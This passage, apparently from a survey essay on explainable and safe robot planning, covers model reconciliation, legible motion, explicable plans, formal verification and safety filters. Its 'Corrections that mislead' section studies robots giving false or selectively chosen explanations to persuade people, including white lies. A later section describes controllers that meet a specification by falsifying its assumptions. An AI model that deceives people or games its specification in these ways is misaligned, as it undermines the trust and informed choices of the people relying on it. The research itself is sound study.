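In one of the paper's examples, the top-scoring explanation would raise the person's confidence in the conclusion from 50% to 100%. But she gives the explanation less than a 10% chance of being true, because it contradicts something else she believes. The paper therefore adds a second component, the beliefs she should give up. Once she drops the conflicting belief, she gives the explanation a 50% chance of being true. In the hospital, the nurse may think the corridor is often blocked because porters used to leave trolleys there. "One in five" will sound wrong to her until she hears that the porters now park them elsewhere.

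Even an explanation that fits the person's beliefs may not suit her. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users valued corrections differently even when the corrections were equivalent in theory. The robot therefore can't choose among several minimal explanations by length alone.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Vasileiou and colleagues still assume that the robot's model is correct. Their definition of a complete explanation is based on comparing the nurse's beliefs with the robot's model, not with the actual corridor. "One in five" will therefore still count as a complete explanation even if building work has made her estimate the correct one.

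Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, let the user and the robot correct each other. Their system runs on a wheelchair with a robotic arm, built for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a large language model matches her words to the robot's records. The system then checks whether the robot knows that type of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has located the object, and whether a precondition is missing. It reports the mismatch it finds. The system doesn't need a full model of the user's beliefs, because the relevant one is clear from her question. For example, someone who asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup" evidently thinks the robot can see it.

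The user can then contradict the explanation. If the robot reports that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can answer that it is closed, and the system overwrites the robot's belief. If the robot has missed an object, a model that interprets images may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the system adds the object to the robot's records and asks the user to steer the arm towards it. She may not be able to fix every gap, since teaching the robot a new skill often takes an expert. She may also be mistaken, in which case the robot risks adopting her error. A hospital robot could reduce that risk by checking a nurse's claim about blockages against its recent trips.

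### Choosing which parts of a plan to mention

A visitor who doesn't know where the robot is going has no particular mistake for the robot to correct. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) have the robot mention the actions that would most increase the probability she assigns to its true plan and goal. These actions belong to the robot's plan but to few of the other plans she considers possible. For example, "I will hand medicine to the ward nurse" would rule out the laboratory as the destination. If the robot instead recited its plan from the beginning, "I will leave the pharmacy" wouldn't help her, because every delivery starts that way.

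In one study, 10 people watched a simulated warehouse robot in 12 scenarios and tried to identify its goal from three options as it revealed more of its plan. When the robot mentioned the most informative actions first, participants guessed correctly 85% of the time after hearing 20% of the plan, or about two actions. To reach the same accuracy, they needed to hear half the plan when the robot recited it backwards, and almost all of it when the robot recited it in order. The sample is small, and the method assumes that the robot and the listener share the same planning model. The study also didn't test a robot that simply stated its goal. This might have worked just as well, because the most informative actions were usually picking up the required objects and leaving by the required door, which together made up the goal.

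### Corrections that mislead

A robot that can predict how a statement will change someone's beliefs can also mislead them. In the 2017 method, the only safeguard is the rule that every correction must agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that without this rule, the planner could produce explanations that it "knows are not true". Suppose a nurse needs two true corrections before she accepts the corridor, but the false claim that the service door is locked would persuade her by itself. Without the rule, a search for the shortest explanation would choose the false claim.

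Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people online about a similar case, in which one false statement about a blocked door replaces a list of true ones about rubble. Respondents imagined lying to a human teammate, judged a robot that lied to a human, or imagined lying to a robot. They were most tolerant of lying to a robot, with about 60% in favour. Across all the scenarios, respondents split into camps for and against, and opinion was almost the same whether a person or a robot misled the human. They might answer differently if they were the ones being lied to, rather than telling or judging the lie. Many also accepted an explanation that was true but not faithful, because it had played no part in choosing the plan.

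Some people defend lies that benefit the listener. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat healthily. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such cases with doctors who withhold bad news, but they point out that support for this practice has fallen. They add that doctors and patients share an expectation that the patient will regain her autonomy, and that human-machine relationships generally lack such an expectation. They also cite the argument that placebos stop working once patients learn that doctors deceive them.

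A robot that gives only true corrections can still mislead a person by choosing which ones to give. If the ward has a 100-second deadline, the nurse is right to prefer the service route, but she accepts the corridor once the robot tells her "one in five". The correction was true, minimal and complete, but the robot compared the routes by average time, while she needed it to arrive by the deadline. Krarup and colleagues note that the model to be reconciled could include preferences, and here the robot's preference is the one that needs correcting.

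Chakraborti and colleagues defend selective explanation by pointing out that people do it all the time. Doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. The defence is reasonable if the listener can ask for the rest. A robot could give the short explanation first, then the full list of differences on request, along with the measure it used to compare the plans.

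## Choosing behaviour that people can anticipate

Explanations take time, and they only help people who stop to listen. A hospital robot may pass dozens of people on one trip, most of whom just want to know which way it is about to turn. If it moves and plans in ways that people can anticipate, they will have fewer questions. But behaviour that is easy to anticipate is often less efficient and can be less safe.

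### Scoring a movement from the observer's side

In the models that Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2013, an observer who knows the goal expects the path ξ that has the lowest cost C[ξ] as she sees it, and other paths score less the more they cost:

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

If she doesn't know the goal, she has to infer it from the part of the path she has seen. Once the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability she gives to a goal G is

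P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) ÷ exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is how likely she thought the goal was beforehand, and V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of reaching G from Q. Dragan and Srinivasa derive the formula by assuming that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. If the robot is heading to G, the chance of seeing this beginning is the total probability of the paths to G that begin this way, divided by the total for all paths to G. Adding up every path is impractical, so they approximate each total using only its lowest-cost path. The formula therefore compares the lowest cost of reaching G by way of Q with the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. If going to G this way would be a long detour, G is probably not the robot's goal.

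A legible path gives the true goal, G*, a high probability early on:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The function f gives more weight to the early part of the movement. One option is f(t) = T − t, where T is the total duration. The first quarter of the movement then carries 44% of the weight and the last quarter 6%.

Suppose a robot is heading for door A, and an observer initially thinks that doors A and B are equally likely destinations. The minimum path cost from the start to either door is 10. The robot makes a fairly direct move with a cost of 4, after which the remaining cost is 6.5 to reach A or 7.5 to reach B. The total would be 10.5 for A, which is 0.5 above the minimum, and 11.5 for B, which is 1.5 above it. The observer therefore gives A a probability of e^−0.5 ÷ (e^−0.5 + e^−1.5), or 73%.

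If the robot instead exaggerates by swinging away from B, the move has a cost of 5 and leaves a cost of 6 to reach A or 9 to reach B. The excess is now 1 for A and 4 for B, which raises the probability of A to 95% and cuts the observer's doubt from 27% to 5%. The whole path has a cost of 11 instead of 10.5, about 5% more, and its predictability score is 39% lower.

To find a legible path, a program starts with the most predictable one and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. This produces the exaggeration without anyone programming it in. Exaggeration doesn't help when there are other possible goals on both sides of the true one. Swerving either way would then suggest the wrong goal, so the direct path is also the most legible. Near an obstacle, the program may move the path closer to the obstacle than people would expect, giving up some of the robot's safety margin to make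 its goal clear.

The formula also puts no limit on exaggeration. The cost of the path so far, 4 or 5 in the example, is the same for both doors and cancels out, so larger and larger detours can keep raising the score. A real observer might conclude that the robot was broken. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits the cost of the path. The paths within this limit are called a trust region because the model of the observer is only reliable there.

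### What happened when people watched

The original experiment tested whether the two scores match people's judgements. Dragan and Srinivasa report that 432 people, recruited online, watched videos of a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching towards one of two objects close together. The movement was either direct or exaggerated. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it. They scored more for earlier correct answers and nothing for wrong ones.

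On average, participants rated the direct movement 0.8 points closer to their expectations. The exaggerated movement had a mean legibility score of 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the direct one and 2.5 for random guessing. Both results support the theory, but the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in each. The predictability result also didn't hold for HERB, the only real robot in the experiment. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, while another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The robot therefore has to estimate what each observer thinks is efficient, and its estimate may be wrong.

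One remedy is to let people get used to the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa cite preliminary results in which familiarity helped, but much less when the robot moved unnaturally.

A later experiment tested the trust region with 297 people and seven limits on the cost of a dot's path. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected it to fall at the highest limit, 320, but it didn't fall significantly. They suspected their measure was missing confusion in the middle of the movement, so they showed 90 more people only the first half. Confidence and accuracy were higher with a limit of 40 than with no exaggeration or a limit of 320. People who saw the most exaggerated path were also more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

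In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people filled tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one in order to collect the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with three motion planners, in a sequence that varied between participants. One planner produced predictable movements and another legible ones. The third, a standard planner, produced "functional" movements, which reach the goal without hitting anything but may twist and turn on the way. The main test was the third tea order, for which the cups stood close together and the participant didn't know the goal in advance. The researchers measured how long participants took to identify the cup, how long the task took, and how much participants moved while the robot was moving. They also asked about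 trust, comfort and how fluently the team worked.

Participants found predictable movements easier to work with than functional ones, and legible movements worked better still. Some thought the functional movements meant that the robot was searching for something or trying to deceive them. The researchers generated several paths with the functional planner and used the least legible, which put that planner at a disadvantage. They also gave all the movements the same duration, so the study didn't measure any time a robot would lose by taking a longer path.

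Participants also rated the legible movements as more predictable, which contradicts the theory. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people convinced themselves they had expected whichever movement was easiest to work with. In a follow-up where people didn't need to infer the goal, they did rate the predictable movements as more predictable. A robot may therefore lose little by exaggerating its movements when people need to know its goal, but it has no reason to exaggerate when they already know it.

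### Legible plans from a standard planner

A plan made of separate steps can also be more or less legible. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2021) shows how to find legible plans without building a special planner.

The method uses an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans for the true goal. It then translates each plan into the model that the observer is thought to use, and estimates how likely each possible goal would seem to her after every step. This estimate depends on a ratio:

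R = cost of the best plan for the goal ÷ cost of the best plan for the goal that includes the observed actions

R is 1 if the observed actions fit an optimal plan, and it falls as the actions become more wasteful. Because R is a ratio, one wasted step in a 10-step plan counts as much as 10 in a 100-step plan. The program averages each plan's legibility over its steps, subtracts a penalty γ for each unit of length, and picks the plan with the highest result.

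Persiani and Hellström tested this on nine standard planning domains, with 10 problems in each and four possible goals per problem. With 200 candidate plans and no penalty for length, the chosen plans were on average 54% more legible than the optimal ones but more than twice as long. With a length penalty of γ = 0.01, they were 16% more legible and 36% longer. At γ = 0.1, they were no longer than the optimal plans but only 1% more legible.

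The results behind these averages vary widely between domains. When the observer could see every action and there was no penalty for length, plans in a campus domain were 32% more legible but 10% longer. In block stacking, legibility rose to 2.4 times its original level, but the plans became six times as long, because the planner could raise the score by repeating loops of actions. In an intrusion-detection domain, legibility didn't improve at all. Designers therefore can't assume that a robot can make its goal clearer without a much longer plan, or that it can do so at all. The scores also come entirely from the model of the observer, and Persiani and Hellström leave it to future work to check whether people find these plans easier to read.

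### Conforming or explaining

A nurse who already knows that the robot is going to the ward doesn't need a legible plan, but she may still wonder why it is taking a strange route. Explicable planning tries to avoid surprising her. Zhang and colleagues look for the plan π that minimizes

cost(π) + α · distance(π, π_H)

where π_H is the plan the person expects and α sets how much her expectation matters. In the earlier example, the nurse expects the service route, which takes 90 seconds, because she thinks that the corridor takes 120 when it really takes 84. If the distance is the 30 seconds she thinks the corridor would waste, the corridor scores 84 + 30α and the service route scores 90. The robot should therefore take the corridor if α is below 0.2 and the service route if it is higher.

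The robot first needs to know what people expect. Sreedharan and colleagues describe two ways to learn this. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to predict the labels people would give a robot's actions, and calculated a score from those labels. Later researchers started from the person's planning model and used data from participants to learn how different a plan seems from the expected one. Designers can also change the surroundings to make the robot's behaviour more explicable. For example, a hospital could keep trolleys out of the corridor so that the obvious route is always the best.

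The robot could instead take its own best route and correct the nurse's belief, as in model reconciliation. Conforming loses it six seconds on every trip. Suppose telling her the true blockage rate takes 12 seconds. Conforming is quicker if she will only see the robot once, but if she sees it every day, the explanation saves time from the third trip onwards. A robot that passes new visitors on every trip therefore has a stronger reason to conform. In the search-and-rescue study described earlier, plans that matched the commander's expectations had almost three times the cost of the robot's own best plans, which is a strong reason to explain.

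A person's expectations can also change as she watches the robot. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) accounts for this by defining explicability as the probability that the person's model would produce the robot's plan, and updating her beliefs about the model as she sees each action. For instance, if the robot stops at the corridor entrance and then turns away, she may infer that the corridor is blocked and no longer find the service route strange. The method doesn't work when the range of models she might hold differs from the range the robot considers.

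### When the expected behaviour is unsafe

People can also expect a robot to do something dangerous because they are missing a fact. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a robot handing a box to a person. It can put the box at A, which is close to the person but next to a cup, or at B, which is further away. The person expects A. If the cup is empty, knocking it over does no harm, but if it is full, the spill could cause an electric shock. When the person can't see whether the cup is full, a robot that always tries to meet expectations will choose A either way.

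A weighted sum like the one above doesn't prevent this. The weight α compares quantities on different scales, and if it is large enough, the robot will accept almost any loss to meet the person's expectation. Hanni and colleagues instead treat safety as a limit. Let J_H(π) be the expected return of policy π in the person's model, meaning the total reward it should earn, with later rewards usually counting for less. Let J_R(π) be the expected return in the robot's model, and π* the policy with the highest J_R. The robot solves

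maximize J_H(π), subject to J_R(π) ≥ δ · J_R(π*)

The designer chooses a δ above 0 and at most 1. The limit has to hold from every state, so the robot can't make up for a dangerous situation by doing well in others.

Suppose the robot earns 100 points for putting the box at A and 95 for B, and a spill from a full cup costs 2,000 points. If the chance of a spill at A is 2%, the expected return for A is 100 − 40 = 60 when the cup is full, so B is the better choice. With δ = 0.9, the robot needs an expected return of at least 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 points, so it has to choose B. With δ = 0.6, the minimum falls to 57, and the robot would put the box at A, next to the full cup. When the cup is empty, A earns the full 100 points and the robot can do what the person expects.

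The limit therefore depends heavily on how the designer sets δ and scores the harm. It also applies to the average outcome rather than the probability of an accident. If the chance of a spill were 0.5%, the expected return for A would be 90, and even with δ = 0.9 the robot could risk a shock once in every 200 deliveries. Hanni and colleagues explicitly assume that unsafe behaviour has a low return, and leave other criteria, such as how much the outcomes vary, to future work. The formula also works only with positive returns. If the hospital robot scored an 84-second trip as −84, a δ of 0.9 would require −75.6 or better, which even its best route couldn't achieve.

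Several policies may meet the limit, none of them best from every state. The paper's exact method finds every policy that no other permitted policy improves on overall, and proves that it has missed none. A faster method finds just one. Hanni and colleagues tested their methods in simulations and on physical robots. They assume that the robot's own model is correct, that the robot knows the person's model, and that the person expects whatever is best according to her beliefs. If the robot wrongly believes that the cup is empty, the limit will not protect anyone.

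### Can learned policies be made legible?

The methods so far mostly rely on an explicit model, but researchers have applied the same ideas to learned policies. In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang (2022) train an agent to balance its reward against how closely its behaviour matches what a person expects. Like other weighted sums, this objective doesn't limit how much reward the agent gives up to match those expectations. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) add safety limits to the search in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*.

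To make an agent's behaviour legible, Persiani (2022) adjusts its best policy without modifying its learning algorithm, penalizing behaviour that would lead an observer to infer the wrong policy. The adjustment matters most when the agent's preferred action would also be likely under other policies, and the agent then has to trade reward for clarity. In *Guess what I'm doing*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2024) developed a computationally practical method for tasks with uncertain outcomes. They also used the resulting policies as demonstrations for teaching other machines.

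Researchers don't yet know whether this will work for large general-purpose robot models. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers train most of these models to complete tasks, not to move in ways that people can easily read. They leave open whether different training could produce legible movement, or whether a program could steer a trained model towards it while the robot works. Training on human demonstrations may make a robot move as people expect, but the tea experiment suggests that expected movements don't always reveal the goal soon enough. Legibility is also harder to define for these robots, because the formulas need a list of the goals an observer might consider, such as two doors or four cups, and a robot that accepts any spoken instruction has no such list.

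## From a plan that can be read to a safety guarantee

A nurse can check one delivery by reading the hospital robot's plan, but a safety guarantee has to cover every combination of blocked corridors, low batteries and people stepping out of doorways, which is far too many for her to check. To get such a guarantee, engineers can check the robot's decision program against a rule, build a controller from the rule, or add a small program that overrides dangerous commands. Each method proves something about a mathematical description of the robot, so the proof applies to the real robot only as far as the description is accurate.

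### Checking every possible run against a rule

Model checking, which can show that no plan exists, can also test how a robot makes decisions. An engineer supplies a model of everything the robot and its surroundings can do, along with a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* describes a version in which G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step" and X means "at the next step". The model checker follows every decision the robot could make and every event that could occur. If it finds a sequence of steps that breaks the rule, it returns that sequence, as AIhub's *Interview with Christopher Chandler* (2024) explains.

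Suppose the hospital wants the robot to keep out of the way of emergency beds. An engineer writes the rule G ¬(corridor ∧ alarm), meaning that the robot is never in the corridor while the emergency alarm is sounding. The checker finds a violation in which the robot enters the corridor and then the alarm starts. No robot that uses the corridor could be sure of obeying this rule, so the engineer tries G((corridor ∧ alarm) → F aside), meaning that if the robot is in the corridor during the alarm, it eventually pulls over to the wall. This is too weak, because a robot that pulls over an hour later also obeys it. Replacing F with X requires the robot to pull over at the next step. But a step has no fixed length in seconds, so setting a deadline in seconds requires a notation with time limits.

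The proof assumes that the model includes every event that matters, that the rule expresses what the hospital wants, and that the model matches the robot's program. *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, 2019) avoids the last assumption by checking the program itself. In Fisher's design, a "rational agent", a program with explicit goals and beliefs, makes the high-level decisions that a pilot or driver would make, while ordinary controllers handle the movement. The checker runs the agent's code, backtracking to try every branch and detecting violations along the way.

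In this way, engineers could prove that a home-care robot always tries to wake its user when it believes there is a fire. The proof covers only what the robot believes and tries to do, so it doesn't rule out a smoke detector with a flat battery or a speaker that is too quiet to wake anyone. Fisher therefore recommends formal proof for the agent; simulation, testing or monitoring for the controllers; and practical tests for the whole robot. He also points out that engineers seldom receive requirements they can check, since people tend to ask whether a robot is safe, usable or nice.

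In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues argued that nobody can check every possibility in the real world, because no finite model describes it accurately. Engineers have to simplify, and the simplified model will probably be wrong somewhere.

Some model checkers calculate probabilities, such as how likely the hospital robot is to meet a deadline. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) combines model checking with theorem proving, which derives conclusions by logical steps. The results serve as evidence in assurance cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. The method also uses templates to turn requirements in ordinary language into formal statements, a task that otherwise requires an expert.

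Model checking usually takes place before a robot starts work, but it can be fast enough to use while the robot is moving. AIhub's *Interview with Christopher Chandler* (2024) describes how his team used it to plan a short series of manoeuvres whenever a small wheeled robot was about to run into something. In preliminary results, the processing took less than 11 milliseconds. The robot could avoid obstacles, but it couldn't yet head for a destination.

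### Building a controller from the rule

Model checking tests a program that already exists. In reactive synthesis, the engineer writes only the specification, and software constructs a controller that satisfies it. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, use synthesis to build supervisors, which choose a robot's next action each time the previous one succeeds or fails. Their specifications have the form

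assumptions about the environment ⇒ guarantees about the robot

The assumptions and the guarantees can each include starting conditions, safety conditions that must always hold, and liveness conditions that must keep coming true. The software treats the problem as a game in which the environment determines the outcomes, such as a shut door or a failed grasp, and the controller chooses the responses. If the controller has a strategy that meets the guarantees in every case the assumptions allow, the specification is "realizable" and the strategy becomes the robot's supervisor.

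However, an "if–then" statement is also true when the "if" part is false, so a controller can satisfy its specification by making an assumption false. Suppose an engineer assumes that the corridor will always become clear again, and requires the robot to keep delivering medicine. A robot that parks across the corridor makes the assumption false, so it satisfies the specification without delivering anything, although it must still obey its safety conditions. Conner and colleagues test for this loophole by replacing the robot's goal with an impossible one. If the controller can still satisfy the specification, it must do so by violating an assumption.

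A controller can also get stuck. Conner and colleagues compared several ways of writing specifications on tasks ranging from a river-crossing puzzle to quadcopter flight. Some realizable specifications produced controllers that could enter a loop from which they could not reach the goal. Only one of the tested ways of handling retries after a failure produced usable controllers in all six comparisons within the computing limits. The software therefore checks each strategy for deadlocks and traps, and blocks the final program if it finds one.

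Even a controller that passes the audit is correct only relative to its specification. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* adds that correctness also depends on the action model and the "grounding", which links the symbols to real objects. The specification itself can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. For example, F(pharmacy ∧ F ward), a natural translation of "go to the pharmacy and then the ward", also lets the robot visit the ward empty-handed before it goes to the pharmacy.

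### Overriding unsafe commands

A safety filter checks each command from the planner or policy before it reaches the motors. It uses the proposed command, the robot's speed, the distance to the nearest person, a model of how the robot brakes and an upper bound on how fast people move. It can then guarantee that the robot will have stopped by the time a person reaches it.

Suppose the hospital robot travels at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s², while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot covers 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 m before it starts to brake and 1² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.5 m while braking. It needs 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 seconds to stop, and in that time the person covers 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 m. The robot therefore needs a separation of 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.92 = 2.62 m. In general, for a robot with speed v, reaction time t and braking a, and a person with speed u, the separation is

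S = vt + v² ÷ 2a + u(t + v ÷ a)

The filter might check this 10 times a second. Each time, it calculates how large the gap would be at the next check if it let the command through. It passes the command on if there would still be room to stop, and brakes otherwise. At 2.8 m, for example, another tenth of a second at full speed would shrink the gap by 0.26 m to 2.54 m, which is too short to stop in, so the filter has to brake now. The robot starts with room to stop, and at every check the filter either keeps that room or uses it to stop. Repeating this step proves that the robot never runs out of room, whatever commands it receives.

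Sinha and colleagues list two more general techniques among the established methods for physical safety. A control barrier function measures the safety margin, here the gap minus the stopping distance. It limits how fast the margin can shrink as it approaches zero, so the robot slows gradually. Reachability analysis calculates the states from which the robot might be unable to avoid a collision, so a filter can keep the robot out of them.

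The guarantee doesn't rule out all contact, because a person can still walk into the robot after it has stopped. It also requires the sensors to detect everyone within about 3 m, so it doesn't cover someone who steps out of a doorway 1 m away. For someone running at 3 m/s, the robot would need a separation of 4.3 m.

Even if the proof contains no error, its guarantee can also fail because the braking figure it assumes is wrong. If a wet floor halves the braking to 0.5 m/s², the robot takes 1 m to brake and 2.2 seconds to stop, and the person covers 3.52 m in that time. The robot then needs a gap of 4.72 m. If it starts to stop with a gap of 2.62 m and the person keeps walking, it will still be moving at about 0.56 m/s when they meet.

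To be useful, a robot has to rely on assumptions that will sometimes fail, so it needs to detect when they do. If engineers instead assumed the worst from the start, with a wet floor and a person running at 3 m/s, the robot would have to stay 7.8 m from people and would hardly move in a busy corridor.

### Comparing the robot with its certified limits

Fisher and colleagues, mostly at the University of Liverpool, call their proposal for this "self-certification". In ordinary certification, an independent body decides whether a system complies with the regulations. They stress that certification doesn't prove the system is safe, only that it is legally safe enough. It also tends to assume that engineers can list all the hazards beforehand and that the list won't change. But robots wear out and their surroundings change, so these assumptions may fail after a robot has been in use for a while.

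In self-certification, the robot checks whether it is still within the limits that its certification covers. It has a "self model" of its components and how each should behave. If a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10, the robot can conclude that the sensor is faulty. The robot also has a "safety model" with the requirements and assumptions from its certification. Runtime monitors, small programs that track the robot as it works, compare the self model with the safety model. Engineers can often verify a monitor more easily than the whole robot because the monitor is simpler.

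In the paper's example, a drone has to send its flight status to its operator at least once a second. When its health checks detect damage to the antenna, the drone updates its self model. A monitor determines that the drone can no longer send messages, so it can't meet the requirement. The monitor alerts the decision-making agent, which looks for a remedy. If only the receiving side has failed, the drone can still send its status and carry on. Otherwise it may find another way to communicate, or make an emergency landing.

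On the wet floor, the hospital robot's self model would contain its measured braking deceleration, and its safety model would contain the 1 m/s² that the proof assumes. Once the measured value falls to 0.5 m/s², the monitor reports that the 2.62 m guarantee no longer holds. The robot could then increase its separation to 4.72 m, slow to 0.57 m/s so that 2.62 m is enough again, or pull over and call a porter.

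This works only if the robot measures its braking before an emergency, because detecting the wet floor during an emergency stop would be too late. It could test its brakes gently on each trip, but the floor may be dry outside the pharmacy and wet near the ward. Sensor readings that arrive on time but are wrong are also harder to detect than late ones. The monitors can check only the assumptions that somebody has written down. Fisher and colleagues planned to write the first ones by hand, because extracting them automatically from long safety documents would be very difficult. Their paper presents a design, not a working robot. They expect a robot only to detect that it is leaving its certified limits, or is about to, and stop the problem from getting worse, not to recertify itself.

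### Whether safety requires explanations

The separation guarantee doesn't depend on the robot being explainable. The filter works the same way whether the commands come from a planner or from a neural network that nobody understands. Engineers have to understand the filter, but not why the network commanded a higher speed. The filter can even make the robot less predictable, because a nurse may see the robot stop for someone she hasn't noticed.

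Fisher argues that people need to assess why a robot acts as well as what it does. His rational agents decide by reasoning about explicit goals and beliefs, and they record the options they considered, so he describes explainability as coming "for free". One design can therefore make a robot easier to both verify and explain, although not every safety proof needs an explanation, as the filter shows.

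Good records can also provide evidence of safety without any explanation. If a robot completes n trips without a collision, its collision rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 ÷ n per trip, so a thousand clean trips suggest a rate below three in 1,000. Such evidence is strong for common events and weak for rare ones. Suppose human drivers have a minor crash every 500,000 miles and a fatal one every 100 million miles. Over 100 million miles, an equally safe fleet of self-driving cars would have about 200 minor crashes and one fatal crash. If a fleet has only 100 minor crashes over that distance, that is very unlikely to be luck. If it has no fatal crashes, that is only weak evidence of an improvement, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 37% chance of the same result.

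Some standards are too strict to confirm from records alone. Fisher and colleagues note that in aviation, the probability of a catastrophic failure typically has to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this from records would take about three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to fly that many hours.

Records also apply only to the conditions and software that produced them. A thousand trips on dry floors are weak evidence of how the robot will behave on wet ones. If the hospital replaces the robot's policy, the old record is good evidence about the new policy only if someone can show that the two behave alike, and an explanation of how they work might help show this. The filter's guarantee still holds after the change because its proof assumes nothing about the policy. But records can include hazards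 that nobody thought to put in the proof. A hospital would therefore want both the proof, which covers collisions under stated conditions, and the record, which shows how often the robot causes trouble of any kind.

### Hazards that depend on meaning and context

A robot that keeps 2.62 m from everyone can still cause harm, for example by leaving a blanket on a heater. Sinha and colleagues also list handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and mixing bleach with ammonia while cleaning a kitchen as hazards. The danger depends on the objects, the people nearby and the circumstances. Turning off a building's electricity, for instance, is safe only during scheduled maintenance. The harm may also come long after the mistake, whereas a collision filter checks only the next second or two.

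Since nobody can list all such hazards, engineers can't give a filter a complete set of states to avoid. Researchers are developing broader filters that use learned models to predict hazards or judge proposed actions. Sinha and colleagues point out that such filters need to understand safety as broadly as the robot understands its tasks. The filters' judgements may also be wrong, so they don't provide the kind of proof that the separation formula does. Testing is difficult too, because creating dangerous situations in the real world puts people and equipment at risk. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect safety cases for general-purpose robots to rely heavily on simulations, question-and-answer tests and limited trials with real robots.

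Another approach lets people state what matters and turns their words into rules for a planner. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* describes a system called LIMP, in which a language model translates a spoken or written instruction into a temporal logic formula and vision models locate the objects it mentions. The planner then builds a plan that satisfies the formula. If the instruction forbids going near something, the planner treats the area around it as an obstacle.

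The thesis reports tests with 150 instructions in five real environments. On the 39 instructions that combined descriptions of where things were with rules about order or avoidance, LIMP produced a successful plan 79% of the time. Two alternatives, one in which a language model wrote a list of steps and one in which it wrote a computer program, each succeeded 38% of the time. On indirect requests, such as asking for "something I would like" after mentioning fruit, LIMP succeeded 76% of the time and the list of steps 96%. All three systems used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the figures may understate what current language models can do.

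LIMP's planner can satisfy a formula and still get the task wrong, because the formula may misstate the instruction or refer to the wrong object. A readable plan contributes to safety here because LIMP translates its formula back into English, so the user can correct it before the robot moves. The results above don't include any such corrections. The user can also see which objects the system has picked out, but had no way to correct the vision models' misidentifications within the system. These were the main source of error in locating objects.

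The proof also assumes that actions have their expected effects. Another system in the thesis, PACTS, trains a robot's skills to predict which facts will become true as it moves, such as whether it has grasped a cup. A planner can use those predictions to choose the next skill or change the plan. In a simple simulated pushing task, the best version predicted the facts with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for a separate predictor. On two more realistic simulated tasks, PACTS was more accurate than the separate predictor in only two of four configurations. The thesis stresses that PACTS predicts these facts and does not measure them. If the cup slips, PACTS may still predict that the robot is holding it, and a planner that relies on this prediction will continue with a plan that is correct only if the robot still has the cup.

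## Robots run by learned models, and whether their stated plans are the real ones

When a robot follows an explicit planner, the plan exists before the robot moves and determines what it does. A vision-language-action model (VLA) may have no such plan. Some VLAs write out a plan in words before they act, but the same network produces both the words and the movements, and it can choose the movements without using the words.

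### How a VLA produces movement

Many VLAs have two parts. A vision-language model, which developers first train on images and text from the internet, converts the camera images and the instruction into lists of numbers. A smaller network, the action expert, turns those numbers into movement. One example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted it for their experiments in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, using a language model with 2 billion parameters and an action expert with 300 million.

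The action expert learns from demonstrations by a method called flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − t) · a + t · ε

The network learns to predict the difference ε − a from the mixture, the images and the instruction. To move the robot, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference a little at a time. For example, if the demonstrator moved the arm 4 cm and the noise value is 10, the halfway mixture is 7. The difference is 6, and subtracting the remaining half, 3, leaves 4. A different random start can lead to a slightly different movement, even if the images and the instruction stay the same.

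The output is a short burst of movement. On the two-armed robot that Xie and colleagues used, the action expert produces at most 32 steps at a time, or about one second. It is trained by a form of behaviour cloning, which doesn't require a list of steps, preconditions or costs. An engineer who wants to know why the robot picked up one cup before another may therefore find no written plan that explains it. The network might still represent later steps in its internal numbers, but these are unlabelled.

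### Writing a plan before moving

A reasoning VLA writes text, then uses it as an extra input when producing movement. Two such systems appear in several recent tests. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 drives cars and writes a short reason for each manoeuvre. DeepThinkVLA, a research model, controls a robot arm and writes new reasoning before every 10 steps of movement.

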